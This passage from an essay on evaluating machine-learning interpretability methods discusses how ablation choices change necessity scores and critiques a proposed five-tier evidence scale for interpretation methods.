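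where $M$ measures performance. Recall the neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2 + b - 5$, where $b$ is 5 on every prompt, and let $M$ be its average output. If $b$ is replaced with its value from another prompt, nothing changes and its necessity is 0. If it is replaced with zero, the output is always 0 and its necessity is 1. The formula has a place for the replacement but does not specify it, as with the circuit scores that ranked circuits differently under different replacements. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not uniquely correct and that results will depend on the task.

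In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five tiers of evidence instead. The first requires an accurate model and a faithful, relevant explanation. The next three require expert review, stable and unambiguous results, and tests on dozens of datasets, including some with known answers. The last requires a new experiment to confirm something the method suggested. Of the four methods they grade, iterative random forests, which look for stable interactions between features, do best. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions the method had suggested.

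The tiers make it harder to present one successful demonstration as full validation. However, Yu helped develop all four methods, and the work on iterative random forests inspired the tiers, so that method's high grade is weak evidence that the scale is fair. The tiers also mix tests of claims about the world with tests of claims about the model. The heart experiments tested claims about genes, which can be correct without describing how the model made its predictions. Sanchez and Yu give the highest grade in the last tier to another method, which suggests what activates parts of the brain, but they note that its summaries may lose their link to the model. Someone auditing that model would still need the evidence from the first tier, however well the later experiments went.

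A common evaluation can therefore hide disagreements between tests, just as a common formula can hide disagreements between methods. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping a separate score for each claim, as Mueller and colleagues did when they split faithfulness in two. They could also apply Campbell and Fiske's matrix to the evaluation itself, with properties such as completeness and necessity as the traits, and mean and zero ablation as the methods. If completeness and necessity scores from the same ablation correlated more strongly than completeness scores from different ablations, the scores would reflect the ablation more than the property they are meant to measure.
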